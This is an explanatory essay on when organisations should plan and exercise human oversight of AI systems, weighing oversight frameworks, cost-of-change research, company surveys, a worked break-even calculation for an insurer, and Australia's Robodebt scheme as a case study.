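# When to build human oversight into AI development and deployment

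## What human oversight is and when it can begin

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the job of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. A radiologist does this when checking a computer's reading of a brain scan before signing the report. So does an engineer assigned to watch a model in training and halt the run if something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk.

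Any organisation that builds or uses AI has to decide when human oversight starts. Oversight is early if people plan or exercise it from the concept, design or training stage, and late if an organisation first considers it just before release or afterwards. Adding oversight to a system already in use is a retrofit. The usual advice is to start early, on the grounds that it costs less, protects reputation, eases regulatory scrutiny and builds trust. Whether this advice is sound depends partly on what counts as oversight and partly on what people can know and change at each point in a system's life.

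### A working definition

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science, working out what effective oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework. Its definition of oversight has five parts.

Human oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation names particular people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure, so someone who just happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Oversight is often distributed across several people, departments or companies. It includes monitoring, which means continually comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. It also includes intervening, which can range from correcting one output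 to retraining the whole system. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

That last part is demanding, because an organisation can appoint overseers, write down their duties and still prevent nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for failures they had no means of stopping. They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the overseer has to notice a wrong output while the system still appears to be running normally. The hardest is synergy, where people overrule the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone.

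*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, says that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. The first two depend largely on design. A reviewer is a person who checks individual AI outputs or actions and can reject them. Someone must already have built a way for the reviewer to see the relevant evidence in time and a working way to reject an output or action.

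### Three layers and a head scan

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hospital that uses AI to help find acute bleeding on head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Radiologists or emergency doctors then interpret the images and decide what to do. The risks include a missed bleed, a delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

Real-time oversight happens case by case. The radiologist compares the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and can override the tool, look again at a region or ask for a second opinion. Here the radiologist is both the system's user and its overseer, which the framework allows because it assigns roles rather than individuals.

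Systemic oversight covers many cases over time. Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, perhaps weekly or monthly, and again after a software update or a sudden shift in performance. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it, or have the developer recalibrate or retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators read audit findings and reports of adverse events, and they can order retraining or withdraw the tool's certification.

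In each layer, people follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, and intervening if necessary, but one layer can't replace another. A radiologist who corrects one wrong flag can't tell whether the tool does worse for a whole group of patients, because that pattern shows only across many cases. A monthly review can find the pattern, but too late to help today's patient. The systemic layer also depends on records from the real-time layer, since a later committee can't count overrides that nobody logged during the first year.

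### Who approves, who watches and who is responsible

Oversight arrangements also differ in whether the system needs a person's approval before it acts. For example, an insurer might use an AI assistant to read incoming claims and propose what to pay. With a human in the loop, a reviewer approves each proposal before any money moves. With a human on the loop, the assistant settles claims by itself while a person monitors all the settlements, or only a sample, and steps in when needed. Approval protects claimants only if the reviewer really checks each proposal, so the first arrangement may not be safer even though nothing takes effect without approval.

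Reviewers often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In the head-scan case, a radiologist might check a scan less carefully because the tool has not flagged it. Gaube and colleagues also give an example from diabetes care, where a patient with an automated insulin pump may trust the device over physical symptoms.

Redoing all the work by hand would avoid the problem but remove most of the reason for having the system. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed this trade-off in a workshop. They gave four groups of three people, with backgrounds in computer science or psychology, 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A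 workshop with twelve people cannot show how common the difficulty is, but any reviewer with a similar quota would have about as little time per answer.

The provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work, share the work of oversight. One company can be both. Under the AI Act, the provider decides on suitable oversight measures and the deployer assigns competent people to carry them out. This split affects when each can begin, because by the time a deployer buys a finished model, many of the decisions about it have already been made. For the insurer, "early" usually means before it chooses and configures a product, while for the company that trained the underlying model it may mean a year or more before that.

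### What people can still change, stage by stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in the development of a general-purpose AI system, from collecting data to monitoring and updating it after release. The table below covers a wider span, from the first idea to withdrawal, and applies to deployers as well as providers. In practice the stages overlap, and teams go back and forth between them.

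| Stage | What happens | What a person can still alter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The organisation considers using AI for a task | Whether to use AI at all, and for which part of the task |
| Design | Staff choose the model, the data, the screens and the division of labour | Which outputs wait for approval, what the logs record, who can stop the system |
| Training or configuration | The provider trains the model; the deployer sets its instructions and permissions | Training data and methods for the provider; settings and access rights for the deployer |
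| Internal use | The organisation's own staff try the system or work with it | Most settings, and whether to go further |
| Release | The system reaches customers, patients or the public | Whether to release, to whom and with what limits |
| Operation | The system handles real cases | Single outputs, the amount of checking, the scope of use |
| Change | Someone updates the model, the data or the surrounding procedure | Whether to accept the update, and what tests come first |
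| Retirement | The organisation withdraws the system | Who takes over the work, and what happens to open cases and records |

Changes become harder to make over this sequence, but unevenly. Pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so repeating it is expensive if a provider later finds a serious fault in the data. Post-training, which refines the model, is easier to revise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until the results meet their specifications.

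Even within training, the earliest time to intervene is not always the best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on up to 600 billion tokens (word fragments) and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The material included harmful web text that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, tags on harmful passages. With ordinary text generation, the models that first saw this material after 20% or 60% were often the safest. With a method that uses the tags to steer away from harmful text, starting at the beginning worked best. Later starts also meant less safety material in total, although the results did not simply follow the amount. The experiment tested training data, not human reviewers, so it bears on oversight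 only by analogy, but it gives some reason to doubt that earlier is better as a general rule.

Internal use, or internal deployment, means that the developer's own staff use a model before or without public release. It gives people a chance to find faults while the developer still controls who has access. But outsiders know little about this stage, and a powerful model can already do damage inside the company that made it.

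Releasing a model can permanently limit what its provider can do about problems found later. A provider can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, it cannot recall them, and others can more easily remove the safeguards. However, early testing cannot fully replace observing a system in use, because some things can be learned only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

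After an update, people have to reconsider questions they may have thought were settled. Gaube and colleagues note that changes in air traffic control often go through several weeks of incident-free simulation before they take effect. An insurer whose supplier replaces its model overnight has no such testing period unless it arranged one beforehand.

Retiring a system can be difficult because people who have relied on it for years may have lost some of the skill they need to do the work without it, or even to judge its output. An organisation that wants to be able to switch the system off has to maintain that skill while the system is still running.

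### Planning early and checking early

The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, distinguishes design time, when people make technical choices; run time, when the system is operating; and inspection time, when someone examines what it did. A check that takes place only at run time or inspection time can still result from choices made early, at design time.

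Suppose the insurer wants an auditor to re-examine a sample of paid claims every Friday. The audit cannot begin until the assistant has paid some claims, but the insurer can plan for it during design. It can decide that the assistant will store the documents it relied on, that the auditor will have the authority to suspend payments, and that somebody will have time for the audit each Friday afternoon. In other cases, engineers read hundreds of trial outputs before launch, but nobody is assigned to read any afterwards.

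Much of the literature uses "oversight" to mean only checking. The seminar's summary places oversight "typically at runtime", and the AI Act's requirement also concerns oversight during use. Under this narrow definition, an organisation can prepare for oversight early but can hardly exercise it then. The wider usage has a practical advantage because a model in training or internal use already produces outputs that people can examine and stop. Still, planning and checking require different resources and prevent different failures, so evidence that one is worthwhile is not evidence that the other is.

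People may have to oversee some systems mainly through advance planning. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time human oversight may not be feasible when many AI agents (systems that pursue goals and use tools with little supervision) act on one another's outputs. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that people put in place before deployment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

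The difficulty of choosing the right moment predates modern AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. But early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time people know enough, change has become slow and expensive.

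Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution to come. Once the problems were plain, change had become difficult. Collingridge's reason, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was that technologies grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many. The same thing happens on a small scale inside an organisation. Before launch the insurer can redesign its assistant freely but does not know which claims the assistant will misread. By the time it finds out, two years later, it has rewritten its procedures, moved experienced claims handlers to other jobs and promised customers an answer within the hour.

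Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. His answers include keeping several technical options open, preferring designs whose performance suffers little from a wrong decision, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody can tell what a remedy would cost. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established.

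Croy finds a weakness in this advice. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If people really are ignorant about a technology in its early days, they can't estimate what monitoring will cost or how bad the mistakes will be, and the mistakes might be trivial. Judging whether flexibility is worth its price therefore requires some ability to predict. Croy thinks people usually have some. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908.

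The objection is a good one, but an organisation can still plan some AI oversight in advance. The insurer cannot know beforehand which claims its assistant will get wrong. It can know that the assistant will make errors, that hurried reviewers will miss some of them and that a supplier will eventually change the model. That is enough to justify paying for logs, a way to stop the system and a fallback procedure, but not enough to decide how many reviewers to hire or which claims they should read.

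Governments face the dilemma on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive proof. A single organisation has an easier task because it can make different parts of the decision at different times. It has to work out which parts of oversight to settle early, while changes are still easy to make, and which can wait until the system is in use and it is clear where people are needed.

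## Does starting early save time and money?

The consultancy BCG argued in 2025 that organisations should think about human oversight when they conceive and design a generative AI product, while they are still working out the business case. In BCG's view, adding it during implementation or just before deployment is "too late".

### BCG's case for starting early

BCG gives seven reasons why a reviewer at the end of the process often catches little. One is automation bias, which grows as a system keeps being right. The system often gives an answer without supporting evidence, and when it does give evidence, it rarely includes any against the answer. Managers set efficiency targets that leave no time for careful checking. Reviewers may have no simple way to report a wrong answer, or may have to justify their doubts through tedious paperwork. Many overestimate what the technology can do. Some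 have never learned which tasks the system isn't meant for, so they approve answers that are accurate but outside its purpose.

Only some of these good reasons to design the reviewer's job carefully are also reasons to do it early. Training reviewers or writing down the limits of its claims assistant costs an insurer about the same in the week before launch as a year afterwards. Showing reviewers the evidence for and against each payment is harder to postpone, because developers have to build the assistant to produce and display that evidence.

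Efficiency targets are the clearest reason to plan oversight early. Review often takes longer than a system's designers assumed when they set the target, and once a board has approved a project for a promised saving, a manager can't ask for more review time without going back on that promise. BCG therefore recommends including review time in the business case, so that leaders can drop a project that no longer makes sense before they invest in it.

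Suppose a claims handler spends 12 minutes on a simple claim and the insurer receives 50,000 such claims a year. (All figures here are invented.) In its business case, the insurer assumes that a reviewer can check the assistant's proposal in 2 minutes. That would save 10 minutes a claim, or about 8,300 hours a year, worth about 333,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. The assistant costs 200,000 euros a year, so the project looks profitable. If a proper check really takes 8 minutes, the saving drops to about 133,000 euros and the project loses money. The insurer could find this out in a few days by timing experienced handlers on sample claims. If it finds out after launch, it has to choose between a loss and reviews that are too quick to catch much.

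BCG gives no figures for what early or late oversight costs. Its judgement of what counts as "too late" is based on its experience with clients, not on measurement. BCG also sells advice on this kind of project, though this doesn't make its advice wrong.

### What the company surveys compare

Several companies have published surveys that seem to provide the missing numbers. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) reports research by the trade publication CIO.com in which 93% of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, while 7% had embedded it consistently across the organisation. In the same research, 53% of leaders said that having a human in the loop had improved accuracy more than any other outcome.

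ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked respondents how people oversee AI at their organisations. Of these, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said humans step in only when something alerts them to a possible problem. Another 20% did not know. The question was about when a person sees each action, not when the organisation planned its oversight. An organisation can plan an after-the-fact review two years before launch, or add an approval step hastily after an incident. The poll's better evidence about planning is that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

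*Humans at the Helm of AI*, a 2026 report by HFS Research in partnership with the technology company Altimetrik, suggests that much of the oversight now in place is weak. Only 18% of the executives surveyed said that leaders and teams can clearly see how AI arrives at decisions, and only 26% said that human judgement ultimately prevails when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. The report's summary also states that 53% of organisations name human-in-the-loop as their "primary governance mechanism". However, the published question asked for the "top three mechanisms your organization relies on to build trust in AI systems", so the 53% are those who put it among their three choices.

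Two of the surveys link oversight to business results. According to EY (2025), companies with real-time monitoring of their AI are 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. HFS Research compares companies by AI maturity, meaning how far they have made AI a standard part of their work. Among the most mature companies, 82% reported faster and more accurate decisions, compared with 39% of the least mature. Unclear ownership of AI was a problem for 3% of the most mature companies and 25% of the least mature.

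| Survey | Who answered | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| PwC and CIO.com, 2026 | Decision-makers and IT leaders; PwC gives no sample size or question wording | No groups by timing; respondents' views on importance and benefits |
| EY, 2025 | 975 top executives in 21 countries, at organisations with over US$1 billion in revenue | Companies with and without real-time monitoring or an oversight committee |
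| HFS Research, 2026 | 505 senior executives at Global 2000 companies | Companies with high and low AI maturity |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security and related work | No groups by timing; how people oversee AI actions |

None of the four compares early with late oversight. To do that, a researcher would need to know when each organisation began planning oversight for a particular system, find similar systems where the work began at different times, and add up the costs of both, including projects that never reached use. HFS Research comes closest, noting that the leading organisations named an owner for each AI-driven outcome before the system went live, but it gives no figure for this. Its comparison of speed doesn't help either, because it gives the share of low-maturity organisations that need 6 to 12 months to get from idea to implementation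 (47%) but the share of high-maturity ones that do it in weeks (26%). A reader can't tell how many high-maturity organisations also take 6 to 12 months.

Another problem is that the surveys record what executives believe, and a belief can easily be reported as a result. According to the summary of a PwC (2025) survey of 310 American business leaders, nearly 60% of executives say responsible AI "boosts ROI and efficiency" (ROI is return on investment). But the question printed under the chart was about "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from responsible AI and AI governance. An executive who had never measured a return, or whose company had only just written its first policy, could truthfully have chosen that answer.

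Even if the answers were accurate, the direction of cause would be uncertain. A company whose AI already makes money can afford a monitoring team and has more reason to protect the system with one. Good management might also produce both the monitoring and the profits. EY's press release fairly describes responsible AI practices as only "correlated" with performance, but its longer account, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, calls responsible AI "a performance lever" and wrongly says that the data prove it.

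The same account reports that 99% of the companies had lost money through AI-related risks, and conservatively estimates the average loss at US$4.4 million. Companies that had lost more than US$10 million had on average 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, against 6.4 for those that had lost US$1 million or less. This comparison is more relevant to the value of oversight than the revenue figures are, but EY reports no adjustment for company size, and a larger company with more AI in use has more to lose. The figures also don't show when companies added their controls, which could have been before their first AI system or after their fifth.

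All the sponsors have something to sell. PwC and EY advise companies on AI governance, Altimetrik is a technology company, and ISACA promoted its AI courses and credentials in the press release that announced its findings. Even without inventing anything, a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which comparisons to put in the headline. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many organisations value oversight more than they practise it, but they provide almost no evidence on whether starting early is cheaper.

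### The cost-of-change curve

The idea that late corrections cost more comes from research on ordinary software. The software engineer Barry Boehm first reported the pattern in 1976, and his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) plotted it with data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His curve for large projects shows the cost of correcting a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software must do) rising about a hundredfold before delivery. The curve for small projects is much flatter. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recounts that Boehm and Victor Basili later found that a fix after delivery costs about 100 times as much as one during requirements and design, but only about 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems.

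The explanation sounds like common sense. Programmers build on the requirements, so one wrong sentence can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, plus tests and manual pages, that all have to be rewritten. Many managers have used the curve to justify spending more on planning and early checks. Advice to build AI oversight in from the start relies on the same reasoning. It assumes that leaving out a review screen or log, like getting a requirement wrong, can force people to redo much of what they build afterward.

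Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016) looked for the evidence and found less than they expected. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or his related work. They identified nine sources with data from real projects, including the original four from the 1970s, but the raw data for most of these were no longer available. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine earlier studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

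The more recent figures they collected varied widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported at workshops that fixing a defect in a large project after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. A typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. All the teams used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in which developers time their own work to the minute. The developers also recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided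 the time spent on a review or test, including finding, fixing and rechecking defects, by the number of defects it dealt with. They then checked whether defects from the same phase took longer to resolve when they survived into later phases, and whether the difference was more than trivial and unlikely to be due to chance.

The table gives the median time to resolve a defect, in minutes. A dash means that there were too few cases to report.

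| Where the mistake arose | At the earliest check | In unit testing | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Only the increase for planning mistakes was statistically significant. They took three times as long to resolve in unit testing (tests of single pieces of code) as in the first review. Requirements mistakes also took longer once programmers had joined the pieces together, 33 minutes against 13, but the times varied so widely that this could have been chance. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 in system testing. The study is therefore strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in fix times in these projects, but weaker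 evidence against a doubling or tripling.

The study has two limits that matter a great deal for AI oversight. Its teams used TSP, a disciplined method that tries to remove mistakes early, and had found and fixed 44% of their defects before coding began. Menzies and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for projects run in other ways. They suggest that modern tools and methods may have flattened the curve, and that it may still be steep for very large or complicated systems. If early discipline helped keep late fixes easy, the study gives little reason to drop that discipline.

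The second limit is that the data stop at delivery. The researchers point out that the older studies reported steep rises well before delivery, so a strong effect should already have been visible. This is a fair reply to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't settle what happens once customers depend on the software, which is when AI oversight is retrofitted. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* suggests that the rise should be largest once a mistake has become part of a system's architecture, contracts or live data, but presents this as a judgement because its sources contain no measurements of it.

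A later study by an overlapping team, *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020), used records from 1,356 developers who had each completed the same ten training exercises, mostly small statistical programs that took an afternoon. Developers who made more mistakes in design and coding also had more left to fix in testing, with a median correlation of 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking and 0 no relation). Shrikanth and colleagues conclude that early attention to quality reduces rework. That seems plausible, though some developers may simply make more mistakes of every kind. The study also counts defects and does not compare the cost of fixing them early and late, so it doesn't replicate the 2016 result.

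Only the mechanism behind the curve still holds. A late change is expensive when other work depends on what is being changed, and the amount of dependent work varies from project to project. An organisation that cites "100 times" in the business case for its AI oversight is using a figure from large systems of the 1970s.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

None of these studies measured AI systems, and some differences between AI and ordinary software weaken the case for starting early. Some corrections to an AI product are very cheap. If the claims assistant is too generous with water damage, the insurer may be able to rewrite its instructions or lower its payment limit in an afternoon, without a programmer having to trace the consequences through hundreds of lines of code.

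A fault in the underlying model can't be fixed by correcting a single line. The provider has to train the model further, or in a bad case retrain it from scratch, and then repeat its tests because the new training may have changed other behaviour. A deployer that only rents the model can't do this, but it can wait for the provider, work around the fault or find another supplier.

Late corrections to a model may also wear off. Sam and colleagues note earlier findings that safety training added at the end can weaken when someone later trains the model on harmless material for another purpose. In their own experiment, they trained each finished model further on mathematics problems and then retested its safety. The best starting time again depended on how the model generated its text, and the differences were clearest after this further training. A provider that adds a correction late might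 therefore need to repeat it each time a customer adapts the model, and a one-off estimate of the retrofit cost would leave out those repeats.

The experiment also found that starting early did not make models less capable. Models that had the safety material from the beginning averaged 37.2% on standard tests of ability, compared with 36.7% and 35.6% for those that first saw it after 20% and 60% of training. The researchers did not measure financial costs or working time.

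The biggest difference is probably the harm that builds up before anyone makes a correction. Menzies and colleagues counted the minutes developers spent on a defect but not its effect on customers, and most defects in their projects never reached a customer. An AI system in daily use can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before a person notices. If the assistant has underpaid 4,000 claims, changing its instructions might take an hour, but reopening the claims at 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. It would take longer if nobody had arranged to store the documents behind each payment.

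But an organisation can easily spend early money on the wrong thing. The insurer designs its first review procedure when it knows least about the assistant's errors, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, and some of that work will turn out to be useless. Early design also doesn't remove the largest regular expense, reviewers' wages, which the insurer pays for as long as the assistant runs. Any saving from an early start has to come from lower set-up costs, fewer delays and less harm.

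### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose an organisation tries out several AI systems in pilots, meaning small trials, and puts only some of them into use. Four quantities matter:

- E is the cost of designing full oversight at the start of a pilot.
- L is the cost of adding it later, to a system already in use.
- p is the share of pilots that reach use.
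- qH is the expected harm before the retrofit is finished, where q is the chance of harm and H is what the harm costs.

An organisation that starts early pays E for every pilot, including the ones it abandons. An organisation that waits pays nothing for the abandoned pilots and L + qH for each of the others. On average, then, waiting costs p × (L + qH) per pilot, and starting early is cheaper when

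E < p × (L + qH).

Suppose the insurer runs ten pilots and three reach use. Early oversight costs 60,000 euros per pilot, and a retrofit costs 150,000 euros. If no harm occurs in the meantime, starting early costs 600,000 euros, while waiting costs 450,000 euros because only three pilots need a retrofit. Waiting is cheaper, even though each retrofit costs two and a half times as much as early oversight.

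Each system that reaches use might also carry an expected harm of 50,000 euros, such as a 10% chance of an error that costs 500,000 euros. Waiting would then cost 0.3 × 200,000, or 60,000 euros per pilot, the same as starting early. If the harm were larger, or more than three pilots in ten reached use, starting early would be cheaper.

By the same formula, if we ignore harm, early oversight pays when the share of pilots that reach use is greater than E divided by L, so the result depends heavily on the cost-of-change curve.

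| Cost of a retrofit compared with early design | Share of pilots that must reach use for early oversight to pay |
|---|---|
| 100 times | More than 1% |
| 5 times | More than 20% |
| 2.5 times | More than 40% |
| The same | Early oversight never pays on cost alone |

An organisation should design full oversight for almost anything it tries if Boehm and Basili's cost ratio for large systems applies. If their ratio for small systems applies, the decision depends on how many pilots succeed. If late fixes cost hardly more than early ones, as in most of the phases that Menzies and colleagues compared, the only reason to start early is to prevent harm.

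The share p is the easiest of these numbers to find, because an organisation can count its own past pilots. In PwC's *Drive successful AI through good governance, oversight and accountability*, a recorded discussion between two of the firm's UK leaders, Claire Reid says a company that gets governance right from the start can spread AI faster. Warren Tucker complains that companies let too many experiments run on, and urges them to end the weak ones quickly. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict here, because the more pilots a company abandons, the more of its early spending on oversight goes to systems that nobody will use.

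### What a small early step changes

Instead of doing all the work at the start or none until later, the insurer can do a small part for every pilot and leave the rest until a pilot has proved worthwhile. For 8,000 euros per pilot, it might store the assistant's proposals and the documents behind them, install a working way to stop the assistant, name a person responsible for the results, and measure how long it takes to check a hundred sample claims properly.

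Suppose this reduces the later cost of completing the oversight from 150,000 to 90,000 euros, because the developers no longer have to rebuild the assistant to get records out of it. Suppose it also cuts the expected harm from 50,000 to 20,000 euros, because staff can stop the assistant sooner and find the affected claims. Three in ten pilots still go into use.

| Plan | Calculation per pilot | Cost per pilot |
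|---|---|---|
| Full oversight at the start | 60,000 | 60,000 euros |
| Nothing until after launch | 0.3 × (150,000 + 50,000) | 60,000 euros |
| Small early step, the rest later | 8,000 + 0.3 × (90,000 + 20,000) | 41,000 euros |

The small step costs less than either of the other plans, and the insurer could spend up to 27,000 euros per pilot on it before waiting became just as cheap. Even if there is no harm at all, the plan costs 35,000 euros per pilot, against 45,000 for waiting. The result depends on the invented savings, and if fewer than about one pilot in eleven reached use, spending even 8,000 euros per pilot on the step would be too much. The step is cheap partly because it leaves expensive decisions, such as how many reviewers to hire, until there are real outputs to look at.

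Running the sample check before the pilot could also save money that the table leaves out. If a pilot costs 100,000 euros and the check shows in one case out of ten that the project could never cover the cost of its reviewers, the insurer avoids an average of 10,000 euros of wasted spending per planned pilot, which alone is more than the step costs.

The same reasoning applies to time. If full early design adds three weeks to every pilot, and a retrofit means suspending the assistant for eight weeks in three cases out of ten, waiting loses an average of 2.4 weeks per pilot and looks slightly better. But a week of suspension is worse than a week of delay, because a delay postpones a benefit nobody relies on yet, while a suspension sends thousands of claims back to handlers who may have moved to other jobs. Early oversight can also cause other delays. PwC's 2025 survey report, which otherwise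 strongly favors governance, warns that committees can become a bottleneck if they must review every AI system.

The formula assumes that a pilot can't hurt anyone, which is reasonable if the assistant only works through old claims whose outcomes are already known. If the assistant pays real claims, waiting risks harm in all ten pilots, including the seven that the insurer later abandons. In the first example, where waiting cost 45,000 euros per pilot, an expected harm of 15,000 euros during each pilot would cancel the advantage of waiting. The expected harm could be much higher for a hospital testing a tool on patients.

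H also has to include losses that fall on other people. An insurer that underpays 4,000 claimants might gain money if none of them notices. If it counted only its own costs, it would conclude that it should wait.

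## Effects on reputation, regulatory scrutiny and trust

Even if an AI's mistakes at first harm only other people, the organisation behind it may suffer later if newspapers report the mistakes, a regulator investigates or customers leave. Advocates of early oversight therefore claim it protects reputation, eases regulatory scrutiny and builds trust. The evidence on reputation comes mostly from disasters, the evidence on scrutiny from legal cases, and the evidence on trust from experiments and surveys. Almost none of this evidence compares early with late oversight.

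### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A computer compared two sets of figures and applied a fixed formula, without any machine learning. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called it "not technically an AI system". The scheme is relevant here because the government removed a human check from decisions about hundreds of thousands of people.

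The Department of Human Services had compared recipients' declared earnings with tax office data for years. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016, the department stopped having an officer examine each case before it sent a notice. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

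The formula was called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claimed benefits for the other 13 and truthfully declared no income. Averaging assigns 500 dollars to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each fortnight on benefits and receives a bill.

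An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry describes the same flaw in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people without standard full-time hours don't have. It is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax and academic years don't coincide. People who failed to answer a notice could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds.

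The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019. In the meantime, several official inquiries took place and tribunal members hearing individual appeals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

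The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that more than A$750 million of this was wrongfully recovered, from 381,000 people, and that there was a settlement of A$1.2 billion. The debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the inquiry was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

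### What earlier checks could have prevented

Sun's summary of the message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), "There should have been a human in the loop", is only partly right. An officer with the student's payslips would probably have seen that the income came from the other half of the year. But an officer instructed to treat the average as real income would have approved the same false debt, and the scheme would have been just as unlawful.

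Checking every case would also have been expensive. At an hour per file, reviewing 20,000 notices a week would have taken more than 500 full-time staff. The government had launched the scheme hoping to save billions of dollars, and it probably could not have promised as much if it had budgeted for those hours. An insurer that leaves review time out of its business case makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

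Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations cover what officials should do before sending the first notice. A new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and ministers should receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. Departments should document the assumptions behind their promised savings so that the finance department can test them. Managers should consult frontline staff while designing a programme, and advocacy groups before carrying it out.

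A legal check at the concept stage could have prevented nearly all the harm and would have cost almost nothing by comparison. The expert in The Conversation found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that Australian governments had developed since the 1980s. The Collingridge dilemma hardly applies here, because a specialist could have found the flaw by reading the existing rules.

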